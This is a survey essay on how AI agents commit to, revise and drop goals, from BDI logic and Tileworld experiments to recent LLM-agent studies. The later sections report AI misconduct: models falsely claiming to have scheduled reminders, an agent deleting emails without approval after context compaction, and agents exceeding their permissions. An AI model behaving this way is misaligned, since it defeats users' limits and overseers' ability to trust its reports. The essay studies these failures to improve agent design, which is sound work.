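An agent that drops a goal without telling anyone can cause trouble for people who depend on it. Levesque and colleagues illustrate this with two drivers, one leading the other home. If the leader has only a personal commitment and realizes he doesn't know the way, he may give up the goal as impossible and could speed off, leaving the other driver puzzled. They therefore define a joint commitment, in which a partner who privately discovers that the goal is finished or impossible takes on a new goal of making sure the other knows. Under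 this rule, an assistant that finds no free rooms may stop looking, but it has to tell Dana. The definition assumes that the message can always get through. Where it might not, the partners can use *q* as an escape clause, for instance by setting an expiry date.

### Three strategies and a withdrawn request

Cohen and Levesque built commitment into the definition of intention. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and goal, and puts commitment into separate rules about how intentions change. This lets a designer choose among several rules without redefining intention.

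Their logic represents the future as a branching tree. Something is "optional" if it happens on at least one branch and "inevitable" if it happens on all of them. Each commitment strategy has the form

INTEND(inevitable ◇*φ*) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇*φ*) until *exit*),

where *φ* is what the agent intends to bring about and *exit* is the condition that releases it. The strategies differ only in that condition.

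To compare them, suppose Dana made her request on Tuesday. On Wednesday, before the assistant has booked anything, she writes that she no longer needs a room. Several rooms are still free. The table also covers a second case, in which she still wants a room on Wednesday but every room is full.

| Strategy | Exit condition | Every room is full | Dana withdraws her request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blind** | BEL(*φ*) | Keeps trying | Books a room |
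| **Single-minded** | BEL(*φ*) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇*φ*) | Stops | Books a room |
| **Open-minded** | BEL(*φ*) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇*φ*) | Stops | Stops, if her message removes the goal |

The single-minded agent responds sensibly when the world changes, but not when Dana changes her mind. It gives up only when it no longer believes that success is possible, and her message doesn't affect that belief. The open-minded agent also stops when every room is full, because Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable. Once it no longer believes this, it drops the goal and then the intention.

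Under the same requirement, the blind agent may intend only what it believes it can achieve, so it has to keep believing that it can get a room for as long as it intends to get one. In effect, it has to reject the news that every room is full. A program built this way would be hard to oversee, since its reports about the world would depend on what it was trying to do.

Even an open-minded agent stops only if a plan or some code treats Dana's message as a withdrawal and removes the goal from the agent's goal store. The designer also has to decide whose messages can do this. Making an agent's goals easier to change helps its user redirect it, but it also helps an attacker do so, and it may make the agent more prone to goal drift, a departure from its assigned goal over a long task. Dropping the intention doesn't undo the assistant's earlier actions, such as placing a provisional hold on room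 4.

Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. It can change its goal but won't reconsider a method once it has chosen one. Such an assistant might agree that Dana no longer needs a room and still finish filling in the booking form. Singh derives the principle that a rational agent shouldn't be more committed to its means than to its ends, which would exclude this kind of agent.

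### Objections to persistent goals

Singh first objects that Cohen and Levesque's theory makes intentions too hard to give up. In his example, Joe intends to go to Mars, then realizes that he doesn't want to go through the training. The theory doesn't let him drop the intention, because he hasn't reached Mars and could still get there. Making the intention depend on his reason for going doesn't release him either, because he still wants to go down in history as a pioneer of space travel.

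One could weaken the exit conditions to let Joe stop when going to Mars becomes too expensive to be worth it. Singh mainly objects to the reasoning that would justify both this change and the original conditions, which amounts to "intend something as long as it is useful". That is true of any rational agent, so the concept of intention adds nothing. To apply the rule, Joe would also have to reassess the trip from moment to moment, which is the effort commitments were meant to spare him.

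His alternative is to treat commitment as an amount of effort. When an agent adopts an intention, it decides how much effort the goal is worth, and it reconsiders only after going well over that amount or running out of easy, safe methods. An assistant might allow half an hour for finding a room and review the task if it takes much longer. A cap on an LLM agent's turns or spending is a cruder version of this. But an effort limit wouldn't help Dana, because the assistant would have used very little of its half hour when she withdrew her request. Singh's theory covers only what happens between one deliberation and the next, so a designer would have to add a rule that her message starts a new deliberation.

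In a later paper, Singh raised three more technical problems. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) describes them and proposes repairs.

Under certain assumptions, one theorem implies that an agent's persistent goal will come true, even if the goal is improbable and the agent does nothing about it. A similar result in Rao and Georgeff's system shows where this problem comes from. They assume that an agent eventually drops every intention, and a blind agent can drop one only by believing that it has succeeded. So a blind agent will always come to believe that it has succeeded, and if its beliefs are always true, it will succeed. Rao and Georgeff admit that the proof works whether or not the agent ever acts on its intentions. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that an agent can't put off acting forever, which makes the outcome depend on what the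 agent does.

Another problem is that an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A persistent goal requires the agent to believe that *p* is false, and an agent that has just chopped at a tree can't believe that it hasn't just done so. Creel and colleagues address this by attaching an expected result to each action. A lumberjack who swings again intends a deeper cut, so the second intention has different content than the first.

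The third problem is that the original definition requires an agent to know every step of an action in advance, so it can't pursue two goals at once without first working out how to interleave their steps. The fix is to distinguish a weak intention, which needs no complete plan, from a strong one, which the agent has when it believes it is carrying out a plan that will work. The assistant can weakly intend to book a room and order lunch, and decide the sequence of steps as it goes.

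Rao and Georgeff object to how Cohen and Levesque's theory handles side effects. The theory is meant to show that an agent needn't intend everything it foresees, but Rao and Georgeff argue that it achieves this only if the agent at some point stops believing that the side effect will follow. A patient getting a filling who is always certain that it will hurt would have to intend the pain. Rao and Georgeff avoid this by letting an agent's goals leave out things it believes are inevitable. The patient can still act on her belief, for instance by bringing a painkiller. However, Rao and Georgeff's agents still intend every logical consequence of their intentions. Creel and colleagues' version also keeps some of the side-effect problem.

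Joe's case matters most to someone building an agent. The problem with repeated actions comes from how the logic describes events, and a program that gives each task its own number avoids it. But every program that stores goals needs conditions for dropping them, and Joe's case suggests that no short list will cover all the good reasons to stop.

### How a new fact changes old intentions

A new fact can undermine an intention without anyone asking the agent to drop it. Yoav Shoham's *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009) treats this as a database management problem. The agent has one database of beliefs and another of intentions. Each intention is an action with a time, such as "buy food at 2 pm". A separate planner decides what to add, and the two databases must be consistent with each other after every change.

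van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, develop this view with the help of Bobby, an imaginary household robot. Bobby has enough money to buy either food or cleaning equipment, but not both. It decides to buy food in the morning and cook in the afternoon. Two rules connect these intentions to its beliefs. If Bobby intends an action, it believes that the action's effects will follow, so it expects to have food by the afternoon. But it doesn't have to believe that the action's preconditions will hold. It only has to avoid believing that they won't.

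This difference lets an agent plan ahead. Bobby can intend to cook dinner for guests who haven't confirmed, assuming they will come. If it learns that they aren't coming, it has to drop that intention.

One change can lead to several others. Suppose Bobby learns on the way to the shop that it has no money. It has to drop its intention to buy food. It then has to drop its belief that there would be food in the afternoon, which depended on that intention, and so also its intention to cook. Van Zee and colleagues call beliefs that depend on an intention weak and all other beliefs strong. A new strong belief can make an agent drop intentions. A new intention can make it drop older intentions and the weak beliefs that came with them, but can never change a strong belief. Otherwise, Bobby could decide that it had enough money because it wanted to go shopping.

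Each intention has a time, so the agent also needn't replan over a problem that may clear up before then, such as a distant traffic jam. If Bobby plans to shop at 2 pm and sees that the shop is closed at 8 am, that is no reason to drop the plan unless Bobby believes the shop will be closed at 2 pm.

Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham worked out formal rules for revising beliefs and intentions together in 2010. Their rules need a test of whether a set of intentions fits the agent's beliefs. Roughly, the agent must consider it possible that every intended action's precondition will hold at its planned time. For Bobby's two purchases, this is

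possible (money for food in the morning ∧ money for equipment in the afternoon).

Bobby's beliefs pass this test even though it can't afford both food and equipment. In a future where it buys nothing in the morning, it has enough money for food in the morning and enough for equipment in the afternoon. Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues pointed out that the test was too weak and proposed a stronger one. In the 2020 version, a sequence of actions has its own precondition. Bobby's beliefs fail that version because it doesn't consider "buy food, then buy equipment" possible as a whole.

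The stronger test can still approve a set of intentions that the agent can achieve only by doing something unacceptable. Van Zee and colleagues imagine that Bobby could rob a bank between the two shopping trips. He could then make both purchases, and if robbery is the only way to afford them, the database may imply that he will rob a bank. The test checks only whether the agent can do everything it intends, so somebody has to separately exclude any unacceptable ways of doing it, for example with a safety rule in the planner.

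Shoham's approach also assumes that the agent has already accepted a new fact or intention, so it doesn't cover whether to accept a new request. Van Zee and colleagues open with a version of Bobby that accepts every request. The robot sets out for beer, turns back when someone tells it to clean, puts down the mop when a friend asks it to clear snow off a car, and never finishes anything, even though its intentions could be consistent at every moment. It needs some resistance to interruption, and how much depends on its surroundings.

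### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Researchers measured this in Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette designed to test agents. In the original version, an agent pushes tiles into holes while objects appear and disappear. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simpler version for *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), in which the agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

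The experiments varied how fast the world changed, how long the agent took to plan, and how committed it was to its plans. The world kept changing while the agent planned. A bold agent carried out each plan to the end before making another, while a cautious agent replanned after every step.

When planning was slow, the bold agent did better. For example, if planning takes four time steps and the hole is ten moves away, the bold agent arrives after 4 + 10 = 14 steps. An agent that plans before each move needs 10 × (4 + 1) = 50 steps, and the hole may be gone by then.

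But a bold agent will keep walking to a hole that has already vanished, so Kinny and Georgeff tested agents that also replanned when their target disappeared. With this addition, the bold agent performed best at every rate of change. They also tried having agents replan whenever a new hole appeared, which was usually worse than ignoring changes altogether. Losing a target makes the current plan worthless, so a new plan is certain to be useful, but most new holes are no better than the current target, so the agent spends time planning only to continue as before.

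These results come from a very simple world. The agents had perfect knowledge of the grid without having to gather it, so noticing that a target had disappeared took no effort. A real agent has to spend time looking. There was also only one type of goal, and nobody ever told the agents to do something else.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the work in a richer version of Tileworld. Agents now had to maintain their fuel supply and stockpile tiles, and they scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. One plan for filling a hole could therefore be better than another, which gave the agents more to think about. They ignored new options that conflicted with their current goals, unless an option was important enough to trigger an override the designer had set in advance.

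Pollack compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate. The difference was statistically significant except in the slowest and fastest worlds. As the world sped up, the advantage of commitment grew, peaked and then shrank. She explains this by two opposing effects. In a faster world, an agent has less time to think, so it gains more from ignoring distractions. But it also completes fewer tasks, so it loses more each time it ignores a good opportunity. She also found that beyond a certain point, extra commitment made no difference.

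### Letting the agent decide when to reconsider

In both of these projects, the designer fixed the agent's level of commitment before the run. That's a problem if nobody knows in advance how quickly the agent's surroundings will change. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge had the agent choose its level of commitment during the run. Their version of the BDI cycle calls a function named "reconsider" after the agent updates its beliefs. If it returns "true", the agent deliberates again and replaces its plan if the “old” one no longer fits. If it returns "false", the agent goes straight to the next action.

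The function has to be much cheaper than the deliberation it controls, or the agent gains nothing by using it. Schut and Wooldridge borrowed a method from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats thinking as one more action. The agent estimates the value of deliberating, subtracts the cost of the time it would take, and compares the result with the value of simply continuing. In their Tileworld tests, this became a short rule. The agent continues if

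distance to target < average distance ÷ estimated number of new holes,

where the average is the agent's distance from every square on the grid, and the estimate covers new holes since the last deliberation. If the average distance is 10 and the agent expects that two holes have appeared, it continues towards a target 4 squares away but reconsiders one that is 7 squares away. The agent doesn't know where or when holes have appeared, only how often they tend to.

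Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold one and a cautious one on a grid 20 squares wide, where planning took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did best at every rate of change. Of the other two, the bold agent did better up to a rate of about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80, and the cautious agent did better above it. As planning took longer, the cautious agent's score fell most, and the adaptive agent's score came close to the bold agent's. Schut and Wooldridge still consider the adaptive agent better in those conditions because it made far fewer moves.

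This is good evidence that an agent can adjust its own commitment, but weaker evidence that it should. The bold agent in this comparison never replanned partway through a plan, even when its target had disappeared. Kinny and Georgeff had already found that a bold agent was much harder to beat if it replanned when its target disappeared, but Schut and Wooldridge didn't test the adaptive agent against that version.

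The adaptive agent also became less committed as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent plans, so it should replan sooner. The general method has a term for planning time, but their Tileworld rule does not. The agent would therefore reconsider more often when each new plan took the longest, which may be why it lost its lead over the bold agent.

### Choosing what should trigger a review

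*Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) defines a perfect policy as one under which the agent deliberates exactly when doing so would change its intentions. No agent can meet this standard reliably, because it would have to know the result of deliberating before it started. An agent can only watch for events that tend to make a change worthwhile.

One example is Milou, a simulated robot that collects potato crisps from rooms A and B for testing in a laboratory. Milou's navigation system sends two numbers between 0 and 1 to the program that manages its intentions. One measures how far Milou has achieved its current intention, and the other measures how suitable its current route is. A rise in achievement or a drop in suitability triggers a review.

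Milou heads for room A and finds the main door closed, so the suitability of its route falls to 0. The navigation system finds another route through a cluttered corridor, but its suitability is only 0.2. The program reviews its intentions and sends Milou to room B first, since the door to A may open in the meantime. When Milou comes back, the door is still closed and suitability drops again. This time no other errand is left, so the program keeps the intention and Milou takes the corridor. The second review changed nothing, so a perfect agent would have skipped it, but the same drop in suitability had led to a better plan a few minutes earlier.

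Parsons and colleagues also added a short delay before each review, which gave the navigation system time to solve the problem by itself. A closed door with an easy way round it therefore wouldn't interrupt the rest of the program. However, Milou's program receives no signal when a new opportunity arises, such as a door opening onto a shortcut.

In all these cases, what triggers a review matters at least as much as how often the agent reviews its plans. An agent that reviews on a fixed schedule will often do so when nothing relevant has changed, and it can still miss the moment when its target disappears. In Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, one well-chosen trigger improved the bold agent's performance, but a poorly chosen one usually made agents perform worse than if they had ignored change completely.

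None of these experiments included a user withdrawing a request, but a withdrawal would be a good trigger for reconsideration because it is rare, is easy to detect, and almost always changes what the agent should do. An agent should therefore respond to one at once, even if it otherwise rarely reconsiders. Pollack's override is one way to build this, because it lets a few kinds of event prompt reconsideration while the agent ignores the rest.

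A review only helps if the commitment strategy lets the agent act on what it finds. A single-minded assistant could reconsider its intentions before every action, read Dana's message each time, and still book the room.

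## Do LLM agents keep their goals and revise them when told to?

A BDI agent keeps an intention until its commitment strategy lets it go. An LLM agent has no such rule unless a developer adds one. As Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe it, the model generates each action from the goal and the history of the run. If *g* is the goal and *h*ₜ is the history at step *t*, the next action is a sample

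*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *g*, *h*ₜ),

where π is the model's probability distribution over possible actions. Nothing in this formula marks the goal as adopted or states when the agent may drop it. The goal is text in the context, and its influence on the next action depends on all the other text there, which grows at every step.

Suppose Dana asks an LLM agent to book a meeting room. The agent might stop looking while she still wants a room and several are free, because a long exchange about lunch now fills most of the context. It might also book a room after she withdraws the request, because the original request is still in the context alongside the withdrawal. Anyone who read a single-minded BDI agent's exit condition could predict that the agent would ignore her change of mind. An LLM agent has no exit condition to read, so developers have to test it to find out what it will do.

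A model's promise doesn't create a commitment either. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests for something to happen later, such as a reminder the next morning. When they had no tools and no information about whether they would ever run again, four small open-weight models promised something they couldn't do, or claimed to have already done it, in 45.9% of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, did so in 4.4%. But even when they had the tool to arrange a reminder or follow-up, all the models sometimes promised one without calling the tool. An overseer should therefore check for the tool call and give the promise little weight.

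### Holding a goal under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built the test that most later work on goal drift starts from. An LLM agent manages a simulated investment fund, and its system prompt tells it either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The stocks fall into two groups, one for each goal, so every purchase shows which goal the agent is serving. The drift score is

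GD = φ_b − φ_e,

where φ_b is the share of the budget that goes to the right stocks in an undisturbed run and φ_e is the share in the test run. If the agent puts 80% into the right stocks when left alone and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2. Negative values count as zero.

In one set of tests, the agent received news of more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but no instruction to change its goal. With a plain statement of the goal, the four models scored 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a few sentences that called the stated goal the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

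Those sentences helped much less when the agent had to switch goals. In a second set of tests, the system prompt told it to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then to minimize emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest condition, though, it was a little slow to sell the ones it already owned. The other models also did worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

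Arike and colleagues altered the agent's history to look for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt was probably not the main cause. When they replaced only the agent's earlier actions and the tool results with random strings, drift grew with the number of strings. They propose that the model continues whatever pattern its history contains, but they call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

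These models are now old. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first test, with the stronger wording, on models from 2025 such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. Each model then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had allowed to drift over 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Most models recovered in a hospital version of the test, where the agent ordered a queue of patients, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

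A BDI agent that takes over a half-finished job gets the goal from its goal store and holds the previous agent's mistakes, if at all, as beliefs about what happened, whereas an LLM agent gets the goal and the mistakes in the same stream of text. As a result, a model that passes every test from a fresh start may still inherit errors when it takes over work from a weaker model.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether models would adopt a new goal. They let each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profit, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. In a BDI agent, a change to the goal store can raise an event that triggers new deliberation.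 In this test, the only sign of the change was a different sentence at the top of a long history of pursuing profit. A developer who changes an agent's goal should probably also announce the change in a new message.

An agent isn't always right to keep its original goal. When a user message contradicted the system prompt from the start, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models usually followed the user. Whether following the user counts as drift depends on who is entitled to set the goal. A BDI agent's designer decides this, but in an LLM agent it is determined by training unless the developer specifies it. The answer also varies between models.

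### Keeping the goal but losing its limits

An agent can pursue the right goal and still break the conditions that came with it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the OpenClaw incident. They asked an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the compaction summary had left out the instruction to wait.

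This makes Summer Yue's explanation of her own case more plausible, though it can't confirm it. A lost instruction doesn't fully explain the deletions, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction.

Summaries seem to preserve the task better than its conditions. Across several summarizing methods and three kinds of conversation, only 17% of such conditions survived on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, a 2026 paper on real coding sessions, found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent that has lost these instructions still works hard on the task, so it looks committed and the loss is hard to notice.

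Capable models do not reliably stay within their limits either. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents exceeded their permissions when a permitted route was available. Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed at least 90% of their tasks but had drift rates of roughly 43% to 61%. Llama models had drift rates below 18% but completed only 27% to 63% of the tasks. Their drift rates may be lower partly because an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to overstep.

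### Keeping the plan outside the model

One response to drift is to have a second model watch the first. Shen and colleagues built a supervisor that uses little computation at each update to make a yes-or-no judgement about whether stepping in would change the outcome. It reasons at length and sends a correction only when the answer is likely to be yes. This is close to Schut and Wooldridge's "reconsider" function, which also had to use less computation than the deliberation it controlled.

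On seven question-answering benchmarks, an untrained supervisor raised the agent's score by 1.84 points. After training on which interventions had helped, it raised the score by 6.66 points with about one intervention per task. In a team of five agents, the untrained supervisor made results worse. Knowing when to interrupt seems to be a separate skill that a general-purpose model doesn't necessarily have.

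The other response is to keep the plan entirely outside the model. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) does this for an agent that plays puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players must work out the rules for themselves. Language models interpret what has changed on the screen, propose goals and hypotheses, and choose actions. Ordinary code, called the Executive, controls what enters the agent's records. A hypothesis counts as tested only if the model logged a prediction before acting and the code then matched it with the result. The code also compiles and stores a plan, which the part of the agent that chooses actions consults as it goes.

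Arjmandi then switched off the plan store and left everything else running. He compared each action with the plan and counted a step as abandoned if the agent neither took the planned action nor hit the planned target. The abandonment score was 0.00 with the store and 1.00, the maximum, without it. The evidence is thin, because he ran only three trials of each version, all on a single game. One of the trials without the store never produced a plan to compare with, so the 1.00 is based on two runs.

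The measure itself is a bigger problem. An agent with no plan store has no plan to abandon, so the code compiled the plan that the full system would have followed and scored the agent against it. The score of 1.00 therefore means that the agent's actions didn't match a plan it had never received, which doesn't show a lack of commitment. The 0.00 also follows partly from the design, since the full system consults the stored plan while choosing its actions.

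The experiment does support the claim that code can keep a plan unchanged and get a model to follow it for dozens of steps. Testing whether models abandon plans they have adopted would require showing both agents the same plan at the start, leaving it as text in one agent's context, storing it in code for the other, and comparing how long each follows it.

Arjmandi's mechanism for keeping the plan worked, but the plans were never good enough, and the agent never completed a level in 52 runs across all versions. He reports this result prominently and doesn't claim that the system plays well. An early version of the code also credited clicks to the wrong object 96 times in one run, and the errors showed up in the results as drift by the agent, which is a useful warning for anyone building such a monitor.

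### Changing a requirement partway through

Keeping a plan in code makes an agent steadier, but this helps only if the user still wants the same thing. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents whose users change a request partway through a task. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. The agent starts with a request that is incomplete, partly wrong or too restrictive. About 60% of the way through, measured against an uninterrupted run, the user adds, corrects or withdraws a requirement. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed, calculated from the published counts.

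| Model | Requirement added | Requirement changed | Requirement withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| **DeepSeek V3.1** | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| **Qwen3** | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 22% | 18% | 19% |

Withdrawals seem to have been the hardest messages for Opus to use, although the unadjusted figures for them are about as good as the others. Opus completed 50 of the 165 withdrawal tasks even when it never received the user's second message, because the extra requirement happened not to spoil the answer. Of the 115 tasks it failed without the message, it completed 41 with it, or 36%. The same calculation gives 49% for additions and 53% for changes.

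Zou and colleagues didn't test the agents with the complete, correct request from the start, so their results don't show whether failures came from difficulty adapting to a revised request or from ordinary difficulty using websites. Stronger models have also appeared since. The percentages are most useful for comparing models of late 2025 with each other.

A new requirement can invalidate work an agent has already done, so the agent may have to redo that work as well as update its goal. In one of their examples, a user asks how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to Carnegie Mellon University. After the agent has entered a starting point and requested the route, the user adds that the trip starts at Randyland, an art museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it edits the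 form and has the site calculate again.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested newer models and included the comparison that InterruptBench lacks. Each model received the same final task either all at once or through a conversation in which the request changed. On school mathematics problems, GPT 5.5 solved 99% when it got the problem in one message and 97% when the user corrected two details during the conversation. It solved 87.5% when the user switched twice to a different but related task, and 80.5% when the user added two details, made two corrections and switched tasks twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two percentage points on programming tasks under the same six changes, though that test had just 50 problems.

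So recent models do well when the user corrects a detail, but less well when the user changes the task. Neither benchmark includes a user who withdraws the entire request, as Dana did, so the agent always has something left to finish. An agent gets no credit for stopping in a test that scores only finished work.

### Requirements that no longer apply

Requirements can keep affecting an agent's work after the user has replaced or withdrawn them. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this intent drift in *When Users Change Their Minds*. They turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which the user first gives a wrong value and later corrects it, or imposes a condition and later lifts it. They kept a temporary condition only if obeying it would change the grade, so an agent couldn't ignore the withdrawal and still do well by luck.

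Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score on 627 tasks fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations filled up with outdated information. The conversations also grew from about 13 turns to 37, which might have explained the drop. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.778 when given a single complete request, 0.734 in conversations where nothing changed, and 0.469 in conversations of the same length with changes. The changes therefore lowered its score much more than length did. The effect varied by task, with programming scores falling sharply and scores on a test of tool calls rising slightly.

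Newer models still have this problem. Claude Opus 4.7 earned full marks on 59% of 125 tasks when given the final request directly, and on 18% of the same tasks when it had to work out the request from the most complicated conversations. These conversations are much messier than those of Tack and colleagues, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

To reduce the damage, Zhang and colleagues built StateForge, which adds an explicit record of active requirements. A model updates the record after each user message. If the user withdraws a requirement, the model is supposed to remove it along with any conclusions that depended on it. Van Zee and colleagues' household robot revises its beliefs in the same way when it drops an intention. StateForge places the current record just before the user's latest message, so the agent receives it again each turn.

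| What the agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Conversation only** | 0.367 |
| **Conversation and StateForge's record** | 0.467 |
| **Conversation and a perfect record** | 0.549 |
| **Final request only, in one message** | 0.778 |

The record closed about a quarter of the gap between the first row and the last. Two ordinary methods of shortening the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392, so shortening alone did little. A summary can keep both an old requirement and its replacement, and the agent still has to work out which one applies.

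The case for this particular kind of record is weaker than the table suggests. A later run compared StateForge with simpler recaps that used the same number of model calls and about as much text. StateForge scored 0.428 and the better recap scored 0.441, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Restating what the user wants now is useful, but these results don't show that the restatement has to be a structured list.

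### What a store of commitments repairs

Storing the user's conditions outside the conversation is a good way to keep an agent from forgetting them. In their compaction experiments, Wang and colleagues had a separate program extract these conditions and attach them to each summary. More than 90% of the conditions then survived, and the models complied with them in 93% to 96% of test questions. This large gain takes only a small change to the scaffold, so developers have little reason to leave it out.

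The record is a poor fix for misunderstanding, because in all these systems a language model plays a large part in writing it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced StateForge's entries with correct ones, the agent's score rose from 0.467 to 0.549, so mistakes in the record had lowered its score. A bad record may even be worse than none. When a very small model kept the record, the agent scored 0.156, compared with 0.367 from the conversation alone, although the two figures come from different runs. A wrong entry also lasts longer than a misreading, because the scaffold shows it to the agent again at every step.

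Even a correct entry is only more text in the model's input, and the model may not follow it. With a perfect record, the agent in Zhang and colleagues' test still scored 0.229 lower than on a single clean request. Tack and colleagues also found a shortfall, though a smaller one, when they restated the exact current request to GPT 5.5 at every turn. On database questions where the user switched tasks, this raised the model's accuracy from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single message. The agent that deleted emails in 13 sessions had also just received the instruction again.

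A rule in the scaffold, like the approval check for message 41, works better than a reminder for limiting actions. But such a rule can't make the model search carefully enough for a room, or write a report on the subject the user now prefers.

The hardest problem is getting an agent to drop a goal it should no longer have. A store that only preserves goals makes an LLM agent behave much like Rao and Georgeff's blind agent, which keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) points out that a task field in a scaffold isn't a commitment in the BDI sense unless the program records why the task remains active and which events allow the agent to drop it. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) similarly proposes that the scaffold carry out an adopted plan in checked steps until a trigger, such as new evidence or a failed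 precondition, calls for a review. An entry for Dana's request might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Goal** | Dana has a room for Thursday at 2 pm |
| **Reason** | Dana wants one, according to her message on Tuesday |
| **Drop if** | She has a room, no suitable room is free, or she withdraws the request |
| **Who can withdraw it** | Dana |

The scaffold can test the first two exit conditions against the booking system, but the third depends on what Dana writes. If she writes "Let's just take them to the café", a model has to recognize that she is withdrawing her request. If it doesn't, the store will preserve the old request more effectively than the conversation would have, because the persistence that stops a distracting email from displacing a goal also stops Dana's message from displacing it.

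A simple way round this is to show Dana the list of active goals and let her delete one herself. The scaffold can then remove that goal and refuse any later booking made for it, without a model having to interpret her words. But a booking call that is already running when she deletes the goal may still go through.

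## Can an agent be stopped cleanly in the middle of a task?

Removing a goal from an agent's list keeps the agent from starting new work on it, but doesn't deal with work already under way. If Dana's assistant has placed a provisional hold on room 4 when she withdraws her request, nobody else can book the room until someone releases the hold. To stop cleanly, an agent has to stop acting and also leave things in an acceptable state.

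### Drop, abort, suspend and resume

*Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2015) defines four operations that a BDI agent can perform on a goal or a plan.

- **Drop:** the agent stops working on the task and does nothing else about it.
- **Abort:** the agent stops, runs a clean-up procedure if the task has one, and doesn't return to the task.
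- **Suspend:** the agent stops, cleans up if necessary, and keeps the task so that it can continue later.
- **Resume:** the agent checks that a suspended task still makes sense, makes any preparations it needs, and continues.

Dropping a task is the same as aborting it with an empty clean-up procedure. Harland and colleagues consider this appropriate when a goal has succeeded or no longer matters, or when an emergency leaves no time for anything else. In other cases they prefer aborting with clean-up, but few BDI programming languages supported this properly. In Jason and Jadex, for example, a command to abort a goal dropped it without clean-up.

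Their main example involves CALO, an assistant program from the research project that led to Apple's Siri. Alice wants to submit a paper to a conference, and CALO adopts a plan with five subgoals: get a paper number from her company's registry, track her progress on the abstract, obtain clearance to publish, track her progress on the paper, and handle the submission. While Alice writes, CALO can pursue clearance by sending a request to her manager, waiting for an answer and checking that the answer is yes.

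Suppose CALO has the paper number and is waiting for the manager when something more urgent comes up, so Alice suspends the task. Her company allows only active projects to hold clearance, so CALO has to withdraw the request. When Alice returns to the paper, CALO sends a new request. Later she learns that she can't attend the conference and aborts the task. The table shows how each command affects the paper number and the clearance request.

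| Alice's command | Clearance request | Paper number |
|---|---|---|
| **Drop** | Stays on the manager's desk | Stays reserved |
| **Suspend** | CALO withdraws it | CALO keeps it |
| **Resume** | CALO sends a new one | CALO keeps it |
| **Abort** | CALO withdraws it | CALO cancels it |

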